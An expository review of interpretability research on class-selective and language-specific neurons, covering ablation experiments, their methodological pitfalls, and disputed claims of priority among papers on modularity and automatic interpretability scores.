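Morcos and colleagues calculated the class selectivity index of units in three networks: a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. If the networks relied mainly on their selective units, zeroing those units should have raised the error most.

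Selectivity did not reliably predict which neurons a network needed. For digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many highly selective neurons made almost no difference. For CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, selective channels mattered no more than others. Using mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results.

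The CIFAR-10 figure probably exaggerates the negative relationship. Units in early layers mattered more and were less selective, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. In the layer-by-layer analysis, the negative relationship appeared mainly in the early layers and was absent in the later ones.

They also suggested that highly selective units may harm a network, partly because batch normalisation made networks both less selective and more robust to losing units. This is weak evidence, since batch normalisation changes much else about training. They did acknowledge that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features. A fur detector in a network with a hundred dog breeds among its classes would have a low class selectivity index, but the network might still depend on it heavily.

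### Damage to single classes

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect specialised damage. In a network with 365 equally common classes, if removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 23 percentage points without affecting the others, overall accuracy falls by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. By that measure, a unit whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by 0.3 points looks five times as important.

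Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how ablating individual units changed accuracy on each class. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responds to beds. Ablating it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. More than half the units in the same layer, when ablated individually, reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although none reduced overall accuracy by even 1 point.

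The largest of 365 drops can be sizeable by chance, so these figures need a baseline. The researchers randomly rotated the layer's activation space and removed single directions from the rotated version. Removing a real unit damaged the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did.

Selectivity did predict damage measured this way. More selective units tended to have a larger worst single-class drop but a smaller overall drop, so both research groups were right about the quantity they measured.

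Selectivity was less reliable for predicting which class would be hit worst. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on three networks to predict a unit's worst-hit class from its selectivity for all 365 classes. On two new networks, it was right 38 per cent of the time, which is far better than guessing but still wrong for most units. Some of the wrong answers may have been close, such as "bedroom" for "youth hostel".

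Bau and colleagues removed several units at once from their VGG-16 scene classifier. They tested each class by asking the network to tell it apart from all the others, with guessing at 50 per cent. These are the results for ski resorts:

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
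| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units were therefore nearly enough for recognising ski resorts, and without them the network could barely recognise them at all. The pattern held on average across all 365 classes. But the researchers chose the units by measuring how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training images, so the experiment doesn't show that a selectivity score would have found them.

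The top four units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, features that many scenes share. Across the layer, units important to many classes matched a concept better, by IoU, than units important to one class or none. This supports the caution that a unit can have a clear meaning and an important role without preferring any one of the network's classes.

Ablation can also improve accuracy on some classes while reducing it on others. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that accuracy on some classes improved after 10 or 25 per cent of the filters in a layer of VGG-19 were removed. Such gains offset losses on other classes, so an overall average hides even more of the damage.

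### Training networks to be more or less selective

To find out whether networks need to learn selective units at all, Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training objective to

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

The class selectivity index is averaged over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. Because training minimises the loss, a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. With α = −1, a classification loss of 2.00 and an average selectivity of 0.35 give a total of 2.35. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 without changing the classification loss would lower the total to 2.22.

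Those two selectivities come from a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Without the extra term, its units had an average selectivity of 0.35 and its accuracy was 51.6 per cent. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. Accuracy still matched the ordinary network's at a selectivity of 0.12, and was worse only below about 0.10. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 was no more accurate with lower selectivity, but it could lose more than half of its selectivity without losing accuracy, and about 95 per cent with a 2-point drop in accuracy.

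Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting tried. With α at 5, the ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent. But the extra term pushes every hidden layer towards class preferences, including early layers, where a detector for edges or colours is probably more useful than a detector for one class. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the selective units in an ordinary network do harm.

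A network might also have kept the penalty low by spreading a class preference over several units, so that no single unit looked selective. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity and found that these became less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective as before. The networks could therefore work without selective individual units, but the layers near the output still had selective combinations.

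If networks don't need these units, it is puzzling that they learn them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a ResNet-50 through 90 passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass, then fell over the next few passes in all but the last of the network's four main blocks. Strongly penalising selectivity in the first three blocks (α = −20) clearly reduced accuracy when the penalty applied from the start of training, but made little difference when it began after the first pass.

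Ranadive and colleagues conclude that class-selective units are essential early in training and mostly a leftover afterwards. "Essential" is too strong, because penalising selectivity from the start did no noticeable harm with α at −1, and networks that were strongly penalised for only the first few passes slowly recovered. A harsh penalty could also disrupt the start of training in other ways. They have better evidence that most of the network can later do without selective units. In the first three blocks of the trained network, ablating the most selective channels did less damage than ablating random ones. It did more damage in the last block, as expected so close to the output.

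### Language neurons that do little when removed

For language models, the inference that a network needs its selective neurons seemed well supported. Tang and colleagues had used entropy to select neurons for each language, and found that zeroing a language's neurons made LLaMA-2's answers in that language worse. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) applied a different test to neurons selected in the same way.

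The study tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. It compared the entropy method with random neurons and with its own method, which divides credit for the model's output among the neurons, working backwards layer by layer. A neuron counted as specialised for a language if its credit for texts in that language had a few extreme values, relative to other neurons in its layer.

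Their score for a set of neurons is the harmonic mean of two fractions. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons that their method picked reduced accuracy in Vietnamese from 37.2 to 22.3 per cent, a loss of 14.9 points, or 0.40 of the original. English, the worst-hit other language, lost 10.6 points, so Vietnamese accounted for 14.9/(14.9 + 10.6), or 0.58, of the two languages' combined loss. The score is therefore 0.47.

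| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by entropy | 0.001 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| Picked by credit for the output | 0.333 | 0.078 | 0.475 |
| Random | 0.127 | 0.153 | 0.060 |

The entropy method scored near zero, and below random neurons in all three languages. Zeroing the neurons it selected for English lowered English accuracy by 0.03 points, compared with 3.3 points for random neurons. On this test, a neuron's preference for a language did not indicate that the model needed that neuron.

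Le and Li write that their method consistently beat both alternatives, but for Chinese it scored about half as much as random neurons. Its English neurons were not specific to English either, since zeroing them lowered the model's scores in both English and Vietnamese by 24 per cent. Random neurons can score 0.15 because any damage to the target language adds to the score, even if other languages are damaged equally.

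The size of the sets may explain part of the entropy method's failure. In the same model, Tang and colleagues had found only 95 English neurons, 583 Chinese and 836 Vietnamese, out of about 352,000. Disabling so few neurons might do little damage whatever their role. Le and Li had every method select the same number of neurons, and if that number was larger than these counts, the entropy method had to include neurons that its original rule would have rejected.

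The type of test matters too. Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons mostly in the first and last layers, and suggested that the last layers turn the model's internal result into words of a particular language. Without those neurons, a model might struggle to write Chinese but still answer multiple-choice questions correctly. But Le and Li also tested free writing, and without the entropy-picked Chinese neurons the model did no worse there either. Its grade for Chinese answers rose from 2.4 to 2.7 out of 10, though the low starting grade left little room for a fall. The 70-billion-parameter model in the original study had started at 4.3.

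*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to the entropy score, which records only whether an activation is above zero. A neuron whose activation is always near 1 for English and near 5 for six other languages fires equally often for all seven, so it looks completely unselective. Many current models also allow slightly negative activations, which the score counts as "off".

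The alternative is to compare the full distributions of activations. For each pair of languages, the method measures the area the two distributions share, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. It selects a neuron if the distributions for one language, or a small group of languages, overlap little with the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the English neurons picked by entropy did no measurable damage, but ablating those picked by overlap raised the model's prediction error by 1.47 nats on one set of English texts and 1.87 on another. An increase of 1 nat means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token falls to 37 per cent of what it was.

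Chinese was the exception. Ablating the neurons that the overlap method assigned to Chinese alone raised the error on Chinese by only 0.01 nats, compared with 0.33 for those picked by entropy. But ablating the neurons it assigned jointly to Chinese and Japanese raised the error by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. A method that selects only neurons specific to one language can therefore miss the neurons that matter most for that language.

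### Languages but not school subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, also selected neurons purely by their activity and found very large effects. They studied three models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters each and 939,008 neurons in total. One experiment compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and the other compared English-language questions from four subject areas: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

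Their selectivity score is a neuron's average activation size for one domain divided by the sum of its averages for all four domains. A neuron that averages 6 on Chinese and 1 on each of the others scores 6/9, or 0.67. They counted anything above 0.60 as strongly selective. For each domain, they then zeroed the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, measured the damage, and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons.

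| | Languages and code | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons scoring above 0.60 | 0.65 to 1.14% | None |
| Average damage to the matching domain | 1.82 to 3.37 nats | 12 to 18 points of accuracy |
| Average damage to other domains | −0.06 to 0.01 nats | 3 to 8 points of accuracy |

For languages and code, selectivity predicted the damage from zeroing neurons very well. Zeroing the Chinese neurons in the Mistral model raised its error on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which typically makes the correct next token about 5,000 times less likely. Its error on English rose by only 0.013 nats.

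Armstrong and colleagues cite Le and Li's result as evidence that a neuron's activity doesn't show whether the model needs it. Their experiment suggests a narrower conclusion, because they also picked neurons by activity. Le and Li's result may be due to the entropy score, the size of the sets or the choice of test. Two per cent of the Mistral model is about 9,200 neurons per language, roughly 16 times the number of Chinese neurons that the entropy rule found in LLaMA-2 7B. Predicting the next token of Chinese text also directly tests whether a model can still produce Chinese.

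They describe the damage as flat across subjects, but the matching subject lost an average of 12 to 18 points, while the others lost 3 to 8. They attribute the flatness to the elementary science neurons, which disrupted every subject, but general disruption would raise both average losses. The sets seem to have had some targeted effect, even though they contained no neuron above 0.60.

This weakens their main conclusion, that models develop dedicated neurons only where the training text divides into distinct kinds of token, as it does for languages. A simple classifier could identify the subject of a question from the model's activations with over 85 per cent accuracy, so the activations contained this information even without strongly selective neurons. But when Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, they did find partly separate neurons for different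 kinds of reasoning, nearly all in English. The model may therefore need some neurons mainly for biomedicine, even though none are active mainly for biomedicine.

In the same models, the label "code neurons" is clearly too narrow. Zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy on primary-school maths problems, written in English, by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. For the English neurons, the extra loss was 13 points in the Llama model and 2 points or less in the other two. Each figure rests on 150 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but an extra loss of 16 points or more is hard to dismiss as chance. The inputs that excite the code neurons would not have led anyone to expect that the models need them for word problems.

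### How ablation can mislead

One fault of ablation, the standard check on selectivity, is that it misses units with backups, such as duplicate channels that detect dogs. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues, whose results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues when they ablated units one at a time. When they ablated units cumulatively, they found selectivity beneficial.

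Dropout seems to encourage such backups, as the near-copies in Lange and colleagues' networks suggested. Morcos and colleagues expected a network to make only enough copies to withstand the dropout used in training. They trained networks with dropout on images of digits, then removed increasing numbers of units. Accuracy on the training images held up until the share of units removed reached the share that dropout had switched off. Beyond that point, it fell much faster in networks that had memorised random labels than in networks that had learned real ones. Zhou and colleagues found that adding dropout to a layer greatly reduced the damage from losing any one of its units. If removing a unit from such a network does no harm, that is only weak evidence that the unit was not in use.

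Language models probably have many backups for language. Arora and colleagues found numerous language-specific neurons in the model they studied, but none controlled the output language by itself. Ablating these neurons one at a time could make each look unnecessary.

The opposite error occurs when ablation gives a unit a value that the rest of the network has never received. Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to 50, and the next layer has learned to subtract that amount. The neuron carries almost no information about the input, yet setting it to zero could wreck every prediction. This could explain some of the damage from zeroing keystone neurons, whose activations are large and steady. Armstrong and colleagues left the most active 0.1 per cent of neurons out of their sets because removing them harms every domain.

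Replacing a unit's activation with its average is meant to avoid this problem, but it can create another. A channel might have an activation of 10 for the 5 per cent of photographs that show dogs, and 0 for the rest. Setting it to zero would change nothing for the photographs without dogs, but setting it to its average of 0.5, a value it never has, would add a faint dog signal to all of them. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that, in their CIFAR-10 networks, replacing channels with their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero.

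For other units, setting the activation to zero does the most damage. The neuron in the earlier "keys" example had an activation of 5 for the plural prompt and 1 for the singular, and each unit of activation added 0.3 to the model's preference for "are". On the plural prompt, setting the activation to zero lowers that preference by 1.5. Replacing it with the value from the singular prompt lowers the preference by 1.2, and replacing it with the average of the two values, 3, lowers it by 0.6. The neuron's role is the same in all three cases, but using zero makes it look two and a half times as important as using the average does.

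The best replacement value depends on the question. Swapping in the neuron's value from another prompt tests whether it carries the difference between the two prompts, while using an average tests what the model loses when the neuron no longer varies with the input. The overlap study used the neuron's average over the other languages to test what happens when the neuron behaves as though the text were not in its own language. The study also checked that this choice did not put the entropy method at a disadvantage compared with setting the neuron to zero.

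The random baseline needs the same care. Armstrong and colleagues drew one random set of neurons per experiment and used it throughout. In the Qwen model, zeroing that set raised accuracy on the maths problems from 30.7 to 36.0 per cent, which they attribute to sampling variation. With only one random set, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the selected and random neurons comes from an unusual draw. Hod and colleagues had used 19 random sets for every group in their image networks, which at least shows how much the effect of random damage varies.

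## Earlier approaches and claims to be first

Comparing every group with 19 random ones was an advance, but Hod and colleagues make the broader claim that, to the best of their knowledge, their method is the first to assess local specialisation quantitatively "in a way that does not require a human in the loop". Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel claim "the first scalable method" for measuring how interpretable the individual units of vision networks are. Yu and colleagues claim only to be "among the first" to look for decoupled function modules in large language models.

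The claim about vision networks is wrong as worded. The other two hold only if one reads their qualifiers narrowly.

### What came before

Klindt and colleagues trace scores for single units to neuroscience in the 1950s, when researchers found brain cells that reliably fired for dots on a contrasting background or for lines at a particular angle. Such experiments can only reveal a cell's preference among the things the researcher chose to show. Neuroscientists use the term "mixed selectivity" for cells that respond to several unrelated things.

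Researchers in language processing were ranking neurons well before OpenAI's simulation scoring. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues used two methods in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2019). The first ranked neurons by their weights in a classifier trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the activations. The second needed no labels and ranked a neuron highly if separately trained models contained neurons that behaved like it. They checked the rankings by ablating neurons.

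Work on neuron groups is about as old as Network Dissection. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino wrote in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017) that no method existed for finding communities in trained layered networks. Most community detection methods find groups with more links inside than outside. This doesn't work within a single layer, so Watanabe and colleagues grouped neurons with similar connections to the neighbouring layers.

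This showed which neurons belonged together but gave only a rough idea of what each group did. A year later, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, added two measurements. To find out how much a group depends on one input, such as a pixel, they fix that input at its average and measure how much the group's activations change. To find out how much the group affects an output, they fix the group's activations at their averages and calculate

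effect = √(average over inputs of (y − z)²)

where y is the normal output and z is the output with the group fixed. If fixing a group changes the "dog" output by 0.3 on half the photographs and by 0.1 on the rest, its effect on that output is √0.05, or 0.22. The first measurement adds up the changes over all the neurons in a group, so a large group tends to score higher than a small one whatever it does. Random groups of the same size, as Hod and colleagues used, remove this problem.

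Lu and Ester (2019), in *Checking Functional Modularity in DNN by Biclustering Task-Specific Hidden Neurons*, grouped neurons and inputs together without labels, using attribution scores that estimate how much each neuron contributed to each prediction. The inputs in a group had "surprisingly coherent feature patterns", and ablation showed that the groups of neurons were necessary for the network to distinguish inputs.

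*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2021) is about individual weights instead of neurons. To find the part of a network responsible for a particular function, the researchers trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight.

| Work | Single units or groups | Labels needed? | Names a function or only grades? | Checked against people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s onwards: selectivity of brain cells | Single cells | Yes, the researcher chooses what to show | Grades a preference among the choices | No |
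| 2014: Zhou and colleagues, top images | Single units | Yes, from people | Both | People do the scoring |
| 2017: Network Dissection | Single units | Yes, for pixels | Both | Yes |
| 2017–18: Watanabe and colleagues | Groups | No | Measures each group's links to inputs and outputs | No |
| 2019: Dalvi and colleagues | Single units | For one of two methods | Ranks | No |
| 2019: Lu and Ester | Groups | No | Shows which inputs go with each group | No |
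| 2020: *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* | Groups | Only to measure accuracy | Grades | No |
| 2021: *Are Neural Nets Modular?* | Groups of weights | Yes, the researcher chooses the function | Finds the weights for a named function | No |
| 2021: Hod and colleagues | Groups | Only to measure accuracy | Grades | No |
| 2023: Klindt and colleagues | Single units, pairs and directions | No | Grades | Yes |
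| 2024: Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel | Single units | No | Grades | Yes |
| 2026: Yu and colleagues | Groups | No | Names, using a language model | No |

### The first test of groups without a human?

Hod and colleagues' claim to be first depends on their definition of "local specialisation" as a property of groups of neurons. This definition excludes Network Dissection and every other score for single units, but not the work of Watanabe and colleagues, who had automatically measured the roles of groups three years earlier. However, Watanabe and colleagues described each group's role instead of grading how specialised it was.

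Lu and Ester's work is the closest precedent. Like Hod and colleagues, they looked for evidence of both importance and coherence, using ablation for the first and shared features among the inputs for the second. Hod and colleagues mainly added statistics, with a baseline of random groups and a single figure for a whole network that can be compared with chance. They could fairly claim the first automatic test of whether clustering finds groups that are both more important and more coherent than random ones.

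Hod and colleagues must have known of Lu and Ester's work. Earlier in 2021, Filan and colleagues, a team that included Hod, had described Lu and Ester's groups as functionally related and important for classification. They objected that neither Lu and Ester nor Watanabe and colleagues had shown that trained networks were more modular than untrained or shuffled ones. That criticism is fair, but the later paper, which claims to be first, doesn't mention Lu and Ester and cites Watanabe only for a way of visualising what neurons respond to.

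In March 2022, five months after Hod and colleagues' paper first appeared, Lange and colleagues wrote that defining and quantifying modularity "remains an open problem".

### The first scalable score for vision units?

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel claim the first "scalable" method in their abstract and the first "fully automated" measure for vision models in their introduction. Klindt and colleagues had already described their own approach as "fully automated and scalable" in October 2023. They also scored single units in vision networks and checked their approach on the same human data.

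Klindt co-wrote both papers. According to the 2024 paper's statement of contributions, he started the project and proposed basing the measure on image similarity, so the project continued his earlier work. Yet the paper cites that work only as an example of studying directions in activation space and of applying sparse autoencoders to vision models, not as an earlier automatic score.

Network Dissection, subtitled *Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations*, is also a precedent. Once people had labelled the pixels, it could score any number of units without further human work. It would not contradict a claim to be the first measure without concept labels, but the work of Klindt and colleagues would. The claim also needs the word "vision", because OpenAI had scored more than 300,000 neurons in a language model in 2023.

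The 2024 paper by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel has a good claim to be the first to show that the score itself predicts how well people will do on a unit. This is a narrower claim than being first to automate the task, but a more useful result. Klindt and colleagues had compared their program with people only on choices between individual images.

Some of the same researchers had made a narrower claim in 2023, when Zimmermann and colleagues called their dataset of interpretability measurements from psychophysical experiments (controlled tests of people's perception) the first to cover several explanation methods and several models. A narrow claim like this is much easier to defend because each qualifier rules out some earlier experiment.

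### Among the first to find decoupled modules?

Yu and colleagues' claim to be first depends on the word "decoupled". They write that earlier researchers found sets of neurons for functions chosen in advance, and that those sets overlapped heavily. But Filan and colleagues, and the 2020 paper before them, had already used a method that puts every neuron in exactly one group. Dividing a network into groups without shared neurons was therefore not new, though doing it in a large language model may have been.

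Lu and Ester had grouped the neurons in a hidden layer together with inputs before Yu and colleagues did, and the general technique is much older. Spectral co-clustering, one of the methods that Yu and colleagues use for comparison, comes from a 2001 paper on grouping documents and words at the same time. Yu and colleagues add a new objective and a search that covers all the layers of a language model at once.

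The claim to be "among the first" is vague enough to be defensible despite this earlier work. The missing citations matter more than the wording. The reference list omits Watanabe, Lu and Ester, Filan, and Hod, and any of the clusterability papers that used ablation could have supplied the random-group baseline that Yu and colleagues' comparison lacks.

### One project, several titles

Someone searching for precedents could easily mistake the clusterability project for four or five separate discoveries. It began in 2020 with *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. That paper now carries a notice that it has been superseded by *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (March 2021) and *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2021).

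The October paper was first titled *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*. Its abstract was almost the same, but called networks "modular" where the later version calls them "locally specialized". The 2022 paper by Casper, Hod and colleagues and Filan's 2024 account summarise the same line of work. In a table of precedents, all these titles count as two studies, one of whether networks form clusters and one of whether the clusters do anything distinct.

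The 2020 paper began to address the second question before the paper that claims to be first. It included an automatic test of importance, though not of coherence. It divided a classifier of digit-sized images into ten modules and ablated the part of each module that lay in a given layer. A part counted as important if it contained at least 5 per cent of the layer's neurons, and if ablating it lowered accuracy by more than 1 percentage point and by more than ablating any of 100 random sets of the same size.

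They also ablated two groups at a time to work out how groups depend on each other, a method the later papers dropped. Suppose group X was in an earlier layer than group Y, and ablating either one alone did damage. If ablating X did no further damage once Y was gone, they inferred that X passed all its information to Y. This is only a conjecture, since X might become unnecessary for other reasons once Y is gone. The later papers have better statistics, but the scores of Hod and colleagues can't show such relationships at all.

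Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel (2024) presented the vision score at a workshop in March 2024, before the full paper appeared under a slightly different title. The workshop paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, contains the same claim to be first.

### Did safety researchers reinvent existing work?

In 2023, Stephen Casper, a co-author of the clusterability papers, argued more broadly that AI safety researchers who study the insides of networks had repeatedly reinvented or renamed existing work. He attributed this to their small, close-knit community, where he had often heard people advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading the literature.

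The example closest to this subject is the vocabulary of polysemantic neurons and superposition. Bengio and colleagues wrote about "entangled" representations in 2012, and a large literature on disentangling them followed. In 2016, Arora and colleagues used "polysemous" and "superposition" for words with several meanings and the lists of numbers that represent them. Casper objected that in 2020 Olah and colleagues barely engaged with the work on entanglement, which left two groups studying one problem under different names. He granted that a 2022 paper on superposition discussed that work much more thoroughly.

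He also compared working out a network's algorithm by hand with program synthesis, which tries to generate programs automatically. Researchers in that field knew that their methods scaled badly to large problems, so he expected interpretability to scale badly too unless it became automatic.

Some readers agreed with Casper and added examples, such as earlier research on testing whether a simple causal model describes a network. Others thought he had overstated the case. One replied that the work could resemble program synthesis without reinventing it, and that toy problems have often led to theories that solve real ones. Casper answered that toy programs are fundamentally easier to find, and that about six years of work on circuits had shown no clear trend towards practical use. Another critic argued that reinventing and reframing ideas is valuable in itself.

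The clusterability papers offer some support for that last defence. In 2020 they used "clusterable" and "modular" more or less interchangeably. Later terms distinguish how neurons connect from what they do, making it easier to see that a network can have one property without the other. But a new name can also make related work harder to find. Dreyer and colleagues introduced "clarity" in 2025 for a measure very close to the 2023 interpretability index, and a reader who knows only one term may miss the evidence about the other.

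Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe give a more historical explanation in *Mechanistic?* (2024). They describe an established community within natural language processing that studied the insides of language models, and a separate one that formed in parallel and called its work "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" requires a claim about causes, while a broader sense covers any study of a model's internals. The word also came to identify the newer community, and later the whole field, once researchers in the older community adopted it for their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the confusion over its meaning to the divide between the communities.

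A divide of this kind could explain why neuron rankings from 2019 seldom appear in histories that start with image models. It explains less about the three claims to be first, because Hod and Klindt each had a part in earlier papers that contained or described the precedent their claims left out. The work that Yu and colleagues neglected included papers from a safety group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, so each side of the divide has neglected the other's work.

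### What automation gained and lost

Automatic measures let researchers score millions of units instead of the hundreds they could inspect by hand. They could then study questions that hand-picked examples can't answer, such as how units change during training. They could also repeat a measurement thousands of times on shuffled networks or random groups, which would be impractical by hand.

An automatic score leaves out much of what a person learns from studying a unit. Olah and colleagues, for example, also traced the circuits around their curve detectors. A high interpretability score suggests that a unit is worth this effort but doesn't replace it. Most of the automatic methods in the table that need no labels don't name what they find. Network Dissection does, but only with names from its fixed list.

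Automation also changed what counts as success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, proposes to measure how useful an explanation is to people as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people predict a unit's response correctly 80 per cent of the time with its example images and 60 per cent without them, the examples improve accuracy by 20 percentage points. The Machine Interpretability Score estimates only the accuracy with examples. The survey has a similar measure for whether explanations help people find and fix a model's errors, and another for whether different people interpret an explanation in the same way. None of the automatic scores in the table measures whether explanations help people fix errors.

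The 2020 clusterability paper raised the concern that tools offering a little transparency might be mistaken for tools offering a lot, and so give false assurance that a system is safe. It also said that it provided "almost no understanding" of what the modules did.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel point out that researchers might still have to collect more human judgements to improve the scores, because the existing data may be too noisy to show whether a new version is better.
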